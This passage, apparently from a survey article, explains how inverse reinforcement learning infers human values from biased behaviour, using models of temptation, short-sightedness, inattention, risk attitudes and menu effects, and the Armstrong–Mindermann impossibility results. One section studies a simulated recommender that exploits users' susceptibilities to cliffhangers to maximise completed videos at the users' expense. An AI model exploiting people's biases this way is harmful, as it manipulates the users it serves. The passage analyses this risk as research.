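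The researchers found the same pattern in Lunar Lander, a video game in which the learner inferred the landing pad's position from a pilot's steering. They then recorded ten real people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate these players and shifted the learner's model of the pilot step by step from near-perfect play to the imitation. The learner inferred the pad's position more accurately as its model became more like the imitation.

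In all these experiments, the learner inferred a single number and knew the rest of the reward function. It could not mistakenly infer a large penalty and a large delayed reward that nearly cancel, so the experiments do not test the problem that Skalse and Abate identified.

### Why both results hold

Skalse and Abate ask whether a model guarantees a good answer for every possible reward function, so a model fails if there is one counterexample. Hong and colleagues bound the average error for one true reward function. A model can fail Skalse and Abate's test and still do well on most of the reward functions that people actually have. Skalse and Abate acknowledge this and suggest that an analysis based on likely reward functions could give stronger guarantees.

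The two groups also measure error differently. If a person prefers tea by 0.01 and the observer infers that they prefer coffee by 0.01, the squared error is only 0.0004, but the STARC distance is 1 because the inferred preference is backwards. The person would lose very little by getting coffee.

Finally, Hong and colleagues assume that the data single out one reward function. In the course example, this is true if the learner knows the cost. If her discount factor is 0.94 and the learner assumes 0.95, it infers a benefit of 9.9 instead of 10. If the learner knows neither the cost nor the benefit, a cost of 945 and a benefit of about 995 fit her choices equally well. A course with those values would be a loss of nearly 10 at her own discount factor. Skalse and Abate object that real data rarely single out one reward function, and that Hong and colleagues leave open whether log-concavity usually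 holds. Limiting the learner to plausible reward functions could rule out the extreme pairs, but this helps only if the true reward function is among those that remain.

A wrong model of the human can distort the learned reward in ordinary cases too. In simulations by Chan and colleagues, wrongly assuming Boltzmann rationality harmed reward learning far more than any differences between the irrationalities did.

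*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes that a person behaves like a noisily optimal agent whose reward function is close to the person's true one. The value the person loses then grows with the square of the mismatch between the two reward functions. Apart from ordinary estimation error, the learned reward does as well in new environments as the person would. The result is reassuring about slight biases, but it may not apply to a daily compulsion to smoke, which could correspond to a reward function far from the smoker's own.

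### Errors in comparisons

Misspecification can also increase the number of comparisons needed to learn a reward. *The Deterministic Horizon (2026)* analyses the Bradley-Terry model when the learner compares randomly chosen pairs. If the model is exactly right, the number of comparisons needed grows roughly as n log n for n answers. If it is even slightly wrong, the number eventually grows as n². For 1,000 answers, n log n is about 7,000 and n² is a million, before allowing for the size of the deviation and the closeness of the answers. This result covers only the amount of data needed, not the error in the learned reward.

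Errors that cancel out in one dataset may not cancel out in another. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) studies language models used in place of human raters. A judge's errors distort the learned reward when they correlate with the features the reward depends on. Suppose a judge overrates long answers about history and underrates long answers about science. The errors may balance across an even mix of questions, but if the learner selects mostly history questions, it will learn to favour length.

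### Models for particular people

A model that is right on average can still be wrong for each person. Lindner and El-Assady (2022) argue in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions* that models of human feedback should be personal, contextual and dynamic. An expert may be able to demonstrate a task that a novice can only judge. A doctor may check an AI system's information more carefully than someone using a phone assistant. People also learn and tire during an interaction, so a model that fits them at the start may not fit them later.

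These differences matter for the theorems because a single discount factor will be wrong for many users. Pairwise comparisons may not reveal the differences. Raheja and Pochhi report a proof that choices between two answers can't identify the mix of preferences in a varied group of raters, and that rankings of three or more answers are necessary.

Lindner and El-Assady set out 18 research questions but do not test a model of their own. They accept that realistic models will probably make learning harder. They also criticise an existing benchmark, B-Pref, for not drawing on human data when it simulates raters who make mistakes, skip comparisons or give too much weight to recent events. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes a way to use human data without specifying a model of the person. Researchers collect behaviour on tasks where they already know the reward, then train a system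 to map behaviour to rewards.

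## Modelling particular biases and inferring values through them

When researchers know how people tend to go wrong, they can build that tendency into a model of human planning and work out which reward function would make the model behave as the person did. Evans and colleagues did this for temptation and false beliefs. In their simulated town, which has a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut chain, an algorithm infers someone's preferences from their walk to lunch.

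### Two ways to meet temptation

The walkers discount hyperbolically, so an outcome d steps away keeps only this fraction of its value:

$$\frac{1}{1+kd}$$

A larger k means more impatience. With k = 1 and delay measured in days, the formula reproduces the reversal between $100 and $110. $110 tomorrow is worth $55, less than $100 today, but $110 in 31 days is worth $3.44, more than the $3.23 for $100 in 30 days.

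What someone does depends on what they expect to do later as well as on the formula. Naive people expect to weigh the options later as they weigh them now, while sophisticated people correctly foresee that nearby rewards will tempt them. Evans and colleagues illustrate the difference with Alice, who is naive, and Beth, who has similar tastes but is sophisticated.

Each meal has an immediate value and a delayed one. Suppose k is 1, a doughnut is worth 10 when eaten and −5 one step later, and a café meal is worth 10 at both times. Alice starts four steps from a doughnut shop and six from the café, and the shortest route to the café passes the shop. At the start, the doughnut is worth 10/5 − 5/6, or about 1.2, and the café meal is worth 10/7 + 10/8, or about 2.7, so she sets off for the café. At the shop door, the doughnut is worth 10 − 5/2, or 7.5, and the café meal, still two steps away, is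 worth 10/3 + 10/4, or about 5.8, so she goes in and eats a doughnut.

Beth foresees this. She knows that the short route ends in a doughnut, worth 1.2 to her now. An eight-step detour avoids the shop and ends at the café, which is worth 10/9 + 10/10, or about 2.1, so she takes the detour.

The model expresses both kinds of planning in one equation. The expected utility of action a in situation s, seen from a delay of d, is

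$$EU(s,a,d) = \frac{U(s,a)}{1+kd} + \mathbb{E}\left[EU(s',a',d+1)\right]$$

where U is the undiscounted utility and s′ and a′ are the next situation and action. Alice predicts a′ as if she will still be looking at it from a distance, with a delay of d + 1. Beth predicts a′ with the delay reset to zero, which is how both women choose when the moment comes. The probability of each action is proportional to exp(β × EU), so the planner still makes random errors as well as systematic ones.

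### Inferring tastes, beliefs and temptation together

The learner is given only the route. It considers many combinations of utilities, beliefs about which places are open, impatience, noise and type of planner, and starts by treating every value within a set range as equally likely. It then calculates how probable the route is under each combination and updates by Bayes' rule. This gives each combination a probability, so the learner can keep several possible explanations.

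Alice's route is odd for someone without a bias, because if she wanted a doughnut she could have gone to the closer branch. The learner infers that either her choices are very noisy or she is naive. If she is naive, she must prefer the café, since she set off towards it, but not strongly enough to resist the shop. With the numbers above, and ignoring noise, this limits the value of a café meal to between about 4.4 and 12.9 at each of the two times.

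If the noodle shop on Beth's route is closed, another explanation for her detour is that she walked there without knowing this and settled for the café. The learner therefore infers what she believed and what she likes together. If she thought the shop was open, she probably likes noodles, but if she knew it was closed, her route is no evidence either way.

In the best-known example, the learner observes the same person eating a doughnut twice and taking Beth's detour to the café once. A learner that allows only for noise infers that the person prefers doughnuts and treats the café visit as an error. The model of Evans and colleagues gives a probability of 0.59 (95% interval 0.54 to 0.64) that the person prefers the café. Susceptibility to temptation explains why the person ate the two doughnuts, and it also gives them a good reason to take the detour.

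A probability of 0.59 is still close to even, because the learner had data from only three lunches and its starting assumptions made very noisy behaviour quite possible. When the researchers made high noise less likely at the outset, the probability rose, so the conclusion depends partly on the initial assumption about noise.

### Checking the model against human judges

Alice and Beth are fictional, so nobody can check what they really wanted. Evans and colleagues asked people to interpret the same routes. In the first experiment, 120 participants rated explanations on a scale from 1 to 3. They rated temptation highest for Alice's route and avoiding temptation highest for Beth's, above explanations such as a wish for variety or a liking for long walks. The participants had already seen two lunches that suggested a preference for the café, and they knew that the walker had accurate information.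 Both facts make temptation a more plausible explanation.

A second experiment removed this background. The 31 people who saw Alice's route and the 40 who saw Beth's wrote their own explanations, and they mentioned false beliefs and simple preferences more often than temptation. The model also ranked temptation below those two, because temptation produces these exact routes only for a narrow range of utilities.

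In the third experiment, 50 people saw the three lunches, and 54% of them (plus or minus 7 points) inferred a preference for the café. Evans and colleagues compare this with the model's 59%, but the match is weak evidence because the interval includes an even split. The figures also measure different things. The model's 59% is the probability that the café is the favourite, while the 54% is the share of people who named it. If everyone had agreed with the model's probability, everyone should have named the café.

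Agreement with human judges can show that a model interprets behaviour roughly as people do, which is useful because people have practice working out what their friends want. It cannot show that the interpretation is correct, because judges who share a mistaken idea about temptation would approve a model that makes the same mistake. Evans and colleagues list finding a better standard than human judgement among their priorities for later work.

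### Biases as changes to one equation

A simulation can supply that standard, because the researcher sets the true reward function. Chan and colleagues used simulations to compare many biases, and derived each of them from the Bellman equation, which defines the value of a situation to a perfectly rational person:

$$V(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[\,r(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\,\big]$$

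For each action and each situation s′ that might follow, the equation adds the immediate reward r to the discounted value of s′, γV(s′). It then averages these sums for each action, weighted by their probabilities P, and the highest average is the value of s. Because V appears on both sides, a computer starts with a guess and reapplies the equation until the values stop changing. Altering one part of the equation produces a particular kind of error.

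| Part of the equation | Alteration | Resulting bias |
|---|---|---|
| The maximum over actions | Average the actions, with more weight on better ones | Boltzmann noise |
| The probabilities P | Make likely outcomes more certain, or all outcomes more equal | Over- or underestimating one's control |
| The probabilities P | Shift weight towards good or bad outcomes | Optimism or pessimism |
| The reward r | Compress large rewards and multiply losses | Prospect bias, which includes loss aversion |
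| The sum of present and later value | Replace it with a rule that follows the highest reward | Judging an experience by its peak |
| The discounting | Lower γ, stop after h steps, or discount hyperbolically | Short-sightedness |

The researchers generated 20 random environments, each with ten situations and two actions. Three of the situations gave a reward, and each reward could have one of four values, so there were 64 (4 × 4 × 4) candidate reward functions. A simulated person with a chosen bias acted for 3, 15 or 30 steps. A learning algorithm that was given the bias then calculated the probability of each candidate.

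With 30 steps, every bias except prospect bias had at least one strength at which the learner identified the reward function better than it could from a perfectly rational person. Optimism helped the most, followed by treating uncertain outcomes as closer to equally likely than they are, and then Boltzmann noise with β = 10. These comparisons use each bias at its most helpful strength. At many other strengths, especially extreme ones, the person's behaviour was less informative than rational behaviour.

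A bias can make a person's values easier to infer. In one example, a small icy grid contains a hole and two rewards, the larger worth 4 and the smaller worth either 1 or nothing. A rational person walks round the hole to the larger reward in either case, so we can't infer the smaller one's value from their choice. Someone who plans only five steps ahead takes the smaller reward if it is worth anything, so their choice shows whether it has value.

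### What a short-sighted driver reveals, in bits

A bit is the information needed to settle a question with two equally likely answers. Suppose one of Chan and colleagues' simulated drivers is equally likely to prefer high or low speed. Before seeing any driving, the observer has one bit of uncertainty about the driver's preference.

A far-sighted driver merges whatever her preference, so one bit of uncertainty remains and the observer gains 1 − 1 = 0 bits. A short-sighted driver overtakes or merges depending on her preference, so one manoeuvre reveals it and the observer gains 1 − 0 = 1 bit, the most that any driver could reveal.

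The simulation used four equally likely strengths of preference for a target speed, so the observer began with two bits of uncertainty. Drivers who planned three steps ahead gave it about 1 bit of information. An observer would gain exactly 1 bit if two of the four preferences led to overtaking and two to merging. Drivers who planned five steps ahead gave it 0.81 bits, the amount it would gain if only one of the four preferences led to overtaking. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead gave it less than 0.01 bits.

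Missing this information did not always do much harm. Chan and colleagues also estimated the reward weights with a second method, starting it from the true weights to give it the best chance. The weights it recovered from the seven-step driver were far from the true ones, but a car that followed them still achieved 86% of the best possible improvement over driving straight ahead, compared with 94% for weights from the three-step driver. A wrong estimate of how much someone likes speed does little harm when nearly the same manoeuvre is best whatever their preference, but it could do more on an empty road, where the best choice may depend more on that preference.

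The paper also proves that the gap between rational and noisy people can be arbitrarily large, because a Boltzmann-rational person's exact error rate reveals the strength of a preference and a rational person makes no errors. A real observer sees a limited number of choices, so they can only estimate the rate.

### When the observer has the wrong bias

These gains require an observer that knows the person's bias. An observer that assumed Boltzmann rationality with β = 10, whatever the real bias was, could do worse than one that kept its starting probabilities. If all 64 candidates start out equally likely, the true one has a probability of about 1.6%, and an observer can lower that by becoming confident in the wrong candidates.

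In the icy grid, for example, a short-sighted person walks to a small reward nearby because a bigger one lies beyond the steps they consider. The Boltzmann observer assumes that a sensible person would have gone further for a much bigger reward, so it infers that the distant reward can't be much bigger.

A model of a bias does not have to be exact to be useful. In many of the tests, an observer that assumed the right kind of bias at the wrong strength did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. An observer that confused two forms of short-sightedness, a low discount factor and a short planning horizon, also did better than one that ignored short-sightedness. These results are averages over moderate rewards in small environments, so they do not contradict the worst cases in Skalse and Abate, where a slightly wrong discount factor reverses a preference.

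Chan and colleagues simulated all the people in these experiments because they could not assign a bias to a real person, and would have had no reliable record of that person's true reward function to check the inferred one against. The experiments therefore show that a bias can be informative, but not how often real biases are. Chan and colleagues also suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task to a robot, which would make the bias a deliberate way of communicating.

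### Attention and foresight

Later work has modelled biases that the Bellman equation describes less directly. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) models drivers who do not attend to everything on the road. Someone who learned to drive in southern California, for example, may have a habit of ignoring ice. In the model, drivers keep in mind the objects that seem worth the mental effort, though such habits also influence the selection. They then drive perfectly through the simplified scene. A driver with a moderate habit of ignoring ice crosses one icy patch and avoids the next, while a driver with a strong habit crosses both and risks sliding into parked cars.

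The researchers then asked whether ordinary IRL could explain such a driver by wrongly inferring a taste for ice. They gave it the true reward function and let it add a bonus for driving on ice, increase the noise and change the discount rate. The best fit was still poor. The simulated driver crossed two patches about equally often, while the fitted one mostly avoided the second and sometimes never reached its destination. A poor fit like this is useful because it shows that the model of the person is wrong. The smoker's daily purchase doesn't reveal such an error, since a taste for cigarettes predicts it perfectly well. A more flexible reward function might also have hidden the driver's inattention.

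Attention habits are hard to estimate for the objects that matter most. Across 1,000 simulated drivers, the method recovered habits concerning ice and traffic cones well, but not parked cars. The penalty for hitting a parked car is so large that drivers in the model attend to parked cars whatever their habits are. The method also assumes that the observer already knows the reward function, so it infers the bias from the values and leaves estimating both together for later work.

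Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, studied 52 participants crossing a busy road in one simulator and 47 overtaking cars on a highway in another. A standard method assumes that people add up rewards over the whole future. Their method uses several planners that share one reward function but plan different distances ahead, and it estimates which mixture best describes a person in each situation.

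The model correctly predicted 65% of pedestrians' actions, up from 55%, and 72% of drivers' actions, up from 63%. The inferred rewards changed much less. Their correlation with the standard method's rewards was about 0.75 for pedestrians and 0.86 for drivers, only slightly below the correlation between two training runs of the new method, which was about 0.80 and 0.87. Modelling foresight more realistically thus improved the predictions without greatly changing what the model inferred people wanted. Both games awarded points, which may have given everyone similar goals and left little for a better model of planning to correct.

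The study had no independent record of the participants' rewards, so it cannot show which estimate was closer to the truth. Predictive accuracy cannot show this either, because a program that only copied people's actions, and learned no reward, predicted them best, at 69% and 79%. There is some outside evidence that the model measures a real trait. On the highway, the change in a driver's inferred foresight near other cars had a correlation of 0.42 with a questionnaire score for impulsiveness, after controlling for performance. But separate training runs produced rather different estimates of that change.

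### Attitudes to risk

Robots that move among people create small chances of serious accidents, and people do not treat such chances as expected utility theory says they should. Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, build a learner on cumulative prospect theory, Tversky and Kahneman's account of how people evaluate gambles. It transforms outcomes and probabilities separately:

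$$v(x) = \begin{cases} x^{0.88} & \text{for gains} \\ -2.25\,(-x)^{0.88} & \text{for losses} \end{cases} \qquad\qquad w(p) = e^{-(-\ln p)^{\gamma}}$$

The factor of 2.25 represents loss aversion. When γ is below 1, the second formula gives rare events more weight than their probability. With γ at 0.69 for losses, a 1% chance gets a weight of about 5.7%.

Suppose a robot can take a quick path past a group of people or a slow path around them. The quick path is worth 10 if all goes well and −100 if the robot hits someone, which happens 1% of the time. The slow path is worth 5 for certain. The quick path has the higher expected utility, 9.9 − 1 = 8.9. For a user who follows prospect theory, with γ at 0.61 for gains, the successful trip contributes about 7.1 and the collision about −7.4. The quick path comes to about −0.2 and the slow one to 4.1, so this user prefers the slow path.

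A learner that assumes expected utility can explain this preference only by assigning the collision a lower value. The slow path is better only if 9.9 plus 1% of the collision's value is below 5, so the learner infers that a collision is worth less than −490. It misreads the user's attitude to probability as a dislike of collisions almost five times as strong as the user's actual dislike.

Tung and colleagues tested both kinds of learner on simulated users who compared a robot's possible moves around pedestrians. Each move had 50 simulated outcomes, which differed in features such as progress, clearance and collisions. The learner that modelled prospect theory chose better moves when the users followed that theory, and it kept improving with more comparisons. The simpler learner did better when the users followed expected utility, because the other learner's extra parameters made learning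 less efficient. The work has not yet involved human participants.

The study measures regret against the move that the simulated user would have chosen. A robot that scores well is therefore as cautious as its user, but the score does not show whether that level of caution is right. On reflection, some users might decide that a 1% risk should count as 1%, while others might still want extra care around pedestrians. Prospect theory also inspired KTO, a method for training language models on human feedback, which involves the same choice between matching people's attitudes to risk and correcting them.

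*Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2024) models the task separately from the person's attitude to risk. A reward function scores how the task went, and a utility function U converts the total score into its value to the person, who maximises the expected value of U. The person is risk-neutral if U is a straight line, risk-averse if it flattens as the total grows, and risk-seeking if it steepens.

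This allows behaviour that ordinary IRL cannot represent. In the paper's example, someone can take €50 for certain or accept a gamble that pays either €150 or nothing. Most people would be more willing to gamble if they already had €1,000 in their wallet than if it were empty. The options are identical in both cases, so a model based only on the current situation has to predict the same choice.

The reward function and U are difficult to learn together. Lazzati and Metelli assume that the reward is known and infer only U. They prove that even complete knowledge of someone's behaviour in one environment usually leaves many possible versions of U, some of which make wrong predictions when the probabilities or the rewards change. Observing the same person in several environments narrows the possibilities.

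### Choices that depend on the menu

Adding an option nobody wants can change which of the others people choose. In *Preference Learning of Latent Decision Utilities with a Human-like Model*, De Peuter, Zhu and colleagues give the example of two holidays, each with free coffee, where 70% of people choose Paris and 30% choose London. When the travel agent adds a third option, London without the coffee, 40% choose London with coffee. The Boltzmann model cannot produce this increase, because in that model a new option can only take choices away from the existing ones.

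Some researchers have concluded from such reversals that people have no stable preferences. De Peuter and colleagues instead use a model in which preferences stay fixed but people cannot see them clearly. A person has noisy impressions of how good each option is and of which option is better on each attribute, such as price or coffee, and combines them to choose what seems best. The inferior London trip makes London with coffee more appealing because it is clearly the worse of the two, and a person who is unsure how good London with coffee is can reasonably count that comparison in its favour. In this model, the apparently irrational behaviour comes from making good use of poor information.

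The exact calculations would take too long, so the researchers trained neural networks to approximate them. They then fitted the model to four sets of real human choices, about hotels, rented properties, alternative-fuel cars and the shapes of voting districts. An extended version of the model predicted unseen choices better than the Bradley-Terry model in all four. But on the car data, another model, which learns directly from data how the available options affect choices, did better still, perhaps because there were too few sets of options to train the networks properly.

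The voting district data allowed a rarer kind of check, because participants had chosen the more compact of two districts and small groups had separately ranked larger sets. The researchers inferred a utility function from the pairwise choices and compared its ranking with the collected ones, using a measure that is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. The cognitive model scored 0.62 and the Bradley-Terry model 0.16. This is better evidence than predictive accuracy alone, because the rankings come from a different task. But they are still human judgements, so the comparison would miss an error common to both tasks. Compactness is also something people perceive in a district more than something they want.

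The effort of judging an option can also distort what a choice reveals. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, point out that a programmer may reject an AI assistant's rewrite because it is bad or because it is too long to check. In their model, the probability of acceptance is

$$\frac{1}{1+\exp(-\kappa\,(\text{gain} - \text{cost of checking}))}$$

where κ sets how sharply the user responds. With κ = 1, a rewrite with a gain of 3 and a checking cost of 5 has a 12% chance of acceptance. An assistant that ignores the cost would conclude that the rewrite made the code worse by 2.

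The assistant can learn what the programmer values from responses to small edits, which take little effort to check, and how much checking the programmer will do from responses to larger ones. Zhu and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the user will probably reject the proposals that reveal most about this limit. In their simulations, an assistant that planned for this did better than simpler ones when checking was the main obstacle.

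### Whether a system should know our biases

A model of someone's biases also makes that person easier to manipulate. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, argue that an AI system that knows people's irrationalities is more dangerous than one that knows their values. A system with its own goals that knows only people's values has to give them some of what they want in return for their cooperation, whereas one that knows only their irrationalities can exploit them without giving them anything.

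They illustrate this with a simulated video recommender whose goal is to have each user watch a video to the end. Every day it picks one of 1,000 new videos. Each video has five features that relate to what users enjoy, such as genre and story, and five that exploit their irrationalities, such as cliffhangers. Each user has five tastes and five susceptibilities to match. The probability that a user finishes a video is

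$$e^{-\Delta_R^2 - \Delta_p^2}$$

where Δ_R is the distance between the video and the user's tastes, and Δ_p is the distance between its tricks and the user's susceptibilities. Only tastes count towards the user's benefit. A finished video is worth 10 − 100Δ_R², where zero is the value of whatever else the user might have done.

Averaged over 150 users, people finished about 77% of the videos from a recommender given both their tastes and their susceptibilities, but the average value to them was about −2.4. When a recommender always chose the video the user would like best, people finished only 46%, but the average value was about +3. Recommenders initially given only the tastes or only the susceptibilities were equally good at getting videos watched, but the one given tastes did less harm at first than the one given susceptibilities.

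The negative figure depends on the value the model assigns to people's other activities, and on the normative assumption that nobody enjoys a cliffhanger for its own sake. The comparison between the recommenders is more informative. All those that aimed for completed videos moved towards the same harmful behaviour as they learned, including one that began with no knowledge of the user. Keeping a system ignorant of people's biases therefore only delayed the harm, because viewing records contain the same information. The recommender that produced a better result had a different goal.

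Gorman and Armstrong accept that someone who knows both a person's behaviour and how it departs from rationality can deduce the person's preferences. But they would prefer systems to learn values directly, without learning biases first. They especially want a system still in development to know as much as possible about people's preferences and as little as possible about their irrationalities. They note, however, that people often do not state what they really want. A system that learns from people's statements still needs some account of how those statements differ from what people want.

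Their formula shows why a helpful recommender may need to know about the bias. The good recommender in the simulation was given the users' tastes. Suppose instead that it had to infer them from viewing records, and that a user finishes each of two kinds of video 60% of the time. Taking logarithms, Δ_R² + Δ_p² is about 0.51 for both. If Δ_p² is 0.46 for the first kind, Δ_R² is 0.05 and finishing one is worth +5 to the user. If Δ_p² is 0.11 for the second kind, Δ_R² is 0.40 and finishing one is worth −30. Because the completion rates are identical, the recommender can only tell a video the user enjoys from one that wastes their evening by estimating how susceptible the user is to cliffhangers and similar tricks. A recommender optimized for completed videos can use the same estimate to choose better tricks, so users have to be protected through the system's goal and through control over who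 may use what it has learned.

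## Whether behaviour alone can separate values from biases

Every method in the previous section needs someone who already knows roughly how people err and can build temptation or inattention into the planner. Without that knowledge, an observer would have to infer the planner and the reward function together. Armstrong and Mindermann ask whether behaviour alone is enough to determine both. They assume the observer knows the environment and the person's whole policy, meaning what the person would do in any situation, so further observation would add nothing.

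They treat the planner as a function p that takes a reward function R and returns a policy. A decomposition of the policy π is any pair (p, R) for which

$$p(R) = \pi$$

Suppose that Ruth's canteen sells doughnuts and salads, and she eats a doughnut every day. Her friends think she would rather have the salad but gives in to temptation. Their explanation is one combination of values and biases that would produce her behaviour, and there are a great many others.

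### Any reward function fits any behaviour

Theorem 1 in the paper states that for every policy π and every reward function R, some planner p satisfies p(R) = π. The proof is that a planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives satisfies this equation.

Suppose Ruth eats a doughnut every day. She may want doughnuts, salad, or even to destroy the canteen. Her policy can't rule out any of these wants, because her planner, the process that turns wants into actions, might produce the same habits whatever she wanted. The policy rules out only planners that could not produce it from any set of wants.

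The same gap appears when the observer reasons with probabilities. To work out how likely Ruth's behaviour would be if R were her reward function, the observer has to average over planners:

$$P(\pi \mid R) = \sum_{p} P(\pi \mid R, p)\,P(p)$$

P(p) is the plausibility of each planner before the observer sees any behaviour, so behaviour can't supply it. Armstrong and Mindermann see this as an instance of David Hume's point that we can't conclude what ought to be from what is without an extra assumption.

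A cautious machine might hope to limit the damage by choosing a policy that is tolerable whatever Ruth wants. The paper shows how little this can achieve. Let Reg(π, R) be the regret of policy π, the value it loses compared with the best policy for R. Then for any policy π,

$$\max_{R}\,\text{Reg}(\pi, R) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{2}\,\max_{\pi',\,R}\,\text{Reg}(\pi', R)$$

Suppose a machine orders Ruth's lunch, choosing between a doughnut and another meal, each worth between −1 and 1 to her. The most she can lose is 2, when she gets a meal worth −1 and the other was worth 1. A machine that always orders the doughnut risks that full loss. Tossing a coin reduces the worst-case expected loss to 1, the lowest any method can guarantee. Studying Ruth's habits can't reduce it further, because her habits don't rule out any reward function.

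Everitt and colleagues had already proved this bound in 2017 for a learner that sees a corrupted version of the reward. A reviewer of an earlier draft of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper saw little novelty in their version and advised them to emphasise their argument about simplicity instead. The bound also describes a worst case, and an observer could dismiss the arson theory as unlikely because few people who eat doughnuts want to burn down a canteen. But doing so relies on an assumption that did not come from Ruth's behaviour.

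### Why more environments do not help

IRL has a milder ambiguity even when the observer knows the planner. Some of this ambiguity is harmless, such as the arbitrary unit and zero point of the rewards. The rest can matter, but more varied observations reduce it.

Assume for a moment that Ruth plans perfectly. She may eat the doughnut for its taste, which is worth 2 to her, or she may get nothing from the taste and want the energy it gives her in the afternoon, also worth 2. The salad is worth 1 and gives her no energy. Both theories predict the doughnut. In general, *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains, behaviour fixes the reward function only up to a "potential", a number h(s) for each situation s that moves reward from one time to another:

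$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[h(s')] - h(s)$$

Here γ is the discount factor and s′ is the next situation. If we ignore discounting and set h to 2 for an energetic afternoon and 0 otherwise, the formula turns the energy theory into the taste theory.

A change in the canteen can tell them apart. If it starts serving free sweet tea that gives everyone the same energy, Ruth will switch to salad if she wanted the energy and stay with the doughnut if she liked the taste. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys this problem in machine learning and econometrics, and cites a proof that two environments are enough to determine the rewards up to a constant if actions have sufficiently different consequences in the two.

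This remedy works only if the observer knows the planner. The policy in Theorem 1 already covers every situation, including lunch with free tea. A planner that ignores its input returns Ruth's choices there too, so seeing those choices doesn't help the observer learn what she wants.

*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that observation can fail even when the observer knows what kind of bias to look for. The paper models a user who repeatedly chooses among options with unknown success rates and updates beliefs about each option from experience. The user chooses by Thompson sampling, which means drawing a random guess of each option's success rate from those beliefs and taking the option with the highest guess. The observer sees the choices but not their outcomes.

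Suppose a restaurant serves a good meal 60% of the time, and a diner remembers half of the bad meals as good. The remembered success rate is 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4, or 80%. This diner makes the same choices as a diner with accurate memory and the same initial beliefs would make if the restaurant were good 80% of the time. Biechy and colleagues prove that when a user misperceives outcomes at fixed rates like this, no test based on choices alone can reliably detect the bias better than chance, however many choices the observer sees.

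Biechy and colleagues could detect confirmation bias, in which users dismiss more of the bad outcomes the more they already believe in an option. Their observer makes one option fail repeatedly. An accurate user gives up on it, while a biased user keeps choosing it. In simulations, separating the two at a 90% standard took 16 rounds when the observer could force the user's choices and 27 when it could not. The same test can fail for users who misperceive outcomes at fixed rates, and it would be hard to use on people. Biechy and colleagues warn that 16 failures in a row would frustrate users and that systems should never fabricate outcomes.

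This result does not conflict with Theorem 1. A person's full policy includes their reactions to any experiment, so an intervention only reveals more of the policy. The test works because the observer has narrowed the planners down to two that predict different reactions.

### Absurd explanations can be simple

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler theories, is not enough to separate values from biases using behaviour alone. Scientists usually use this principle to exclude explanations that seem contrived, such as a planner that ignores its input. Favouring simplicity also overcomes similar impossibility theorems elsewhere in machine learning.

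They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of an object. A million alternating zeros and ones have low complexity because a one-line program can print them. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have high complexity because no program much shorter than the full list of results can print them.

The paper constructs three degenerate decompositions that fit any policy. They use the following parts:

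- The indifferent planner p_π returns π for any reward function.
- The greedy planner p_g takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The reward function R_π gives 1 for doing what the policy does and 0 for anything else.

The negative of a planner, −p, reverses the sign of the reward function before planning, so −p(R) = p(−R). The anti-greedy planner −p_g therefore takes the action with the lowest immediate reward. If we reverse both the planner and the reward function, the two changes cancel:

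$$-p(-R) = p(-(-R)) = p(R) = \pi$$

The table applies this to Ruth. In the friends' explanation, Ruth values salad at 1 and a doughnut at 0, but temptation is so strong that she takes the salad only if she values it over 1.5 more than the doughnut.

| Decomposition | What Ruth wants | How she plans | What a machine would serve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friends' explanation (p, R) | Salad 1, doughnut 0 | Takes the doughnut unless the salad is worth over 1.5 more | Salad |
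| Indifferent (p_π, 0) | Nothing | Follows her habits whatever she wants | Either |
| Greedy (p_g, R_π) | To do exactly what she does | Takes the highest reward | Doughnut |
| Anti-greedy (−p_g, −R_π) | To avoid doing what she does | Takes the lowest reward | Salad |
| Sign-flipped (−p, −R) | Salad −1, doughnut 0 | Takes the doughnut unless the salad is worth over 1.5 less | Doughnut |

All five explanations predict that Ruth has a doughnut every day. The anti-greedy explanation seems to lead to good advice about lunch only because her friends think she chooses lunch badly. A machine that maximised −R_π would also try to stop her from looking both ways before she crosses the road.

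Ordinary IRL has a solution much like the greedy pair. Rawat and Rust point out that, for a Boltzmann planner, the logarithm of each action's probability is always a reward function that fits the behaviour perfectly. If Ruth chose the doughnut 80% of the time, a reward of log 0.8 for the doughnut and log 0.2 for the salad would reproduce her behaviour without explaining it.

### What the complexity theorems prove

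Two short instructions can turn any compatible pair into a degenerate one. The first applies the planner to the reward function, which gives the policy. The second builds the degenerate pair from the policy, for example by attaching a reward of zero. If the shortest compatible pair takes 10 million bits to write down and these instructions take 200, each degenerate pair takes at most 10,000,200 bits.

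The degenerate pairs are among the simplest pairs compatible with the policy, meaning that their complexity is within some constant c of the minimum (Proposition 7). The pair (−p, −R) has nearly the same complexity as (p, R), because a short instruction turns either into the other (Proposition 8).

Both results assume a "reasonable" programming language, in which these instructions add at most c bits. Someone could design a language in which the character 0 stands for the friends' explanation and every other explanation takes millions of bits. That would be cheating, but researchers have not agreed on what makes a language reasonable. The reviewer of the draft by Armstrong and Mindermann also wanted an upper limit on c, since the results are weaker if c is large.

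Other measures of simplicity have the same problem. Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not exclude the indifferent planner with zero reward, which takes about as long to run as the policy itself. Limiting only the reward function's complexity fails because zero is the simplest reward function, and limiting only the planner's complexity fails because the greedy planner is simple.

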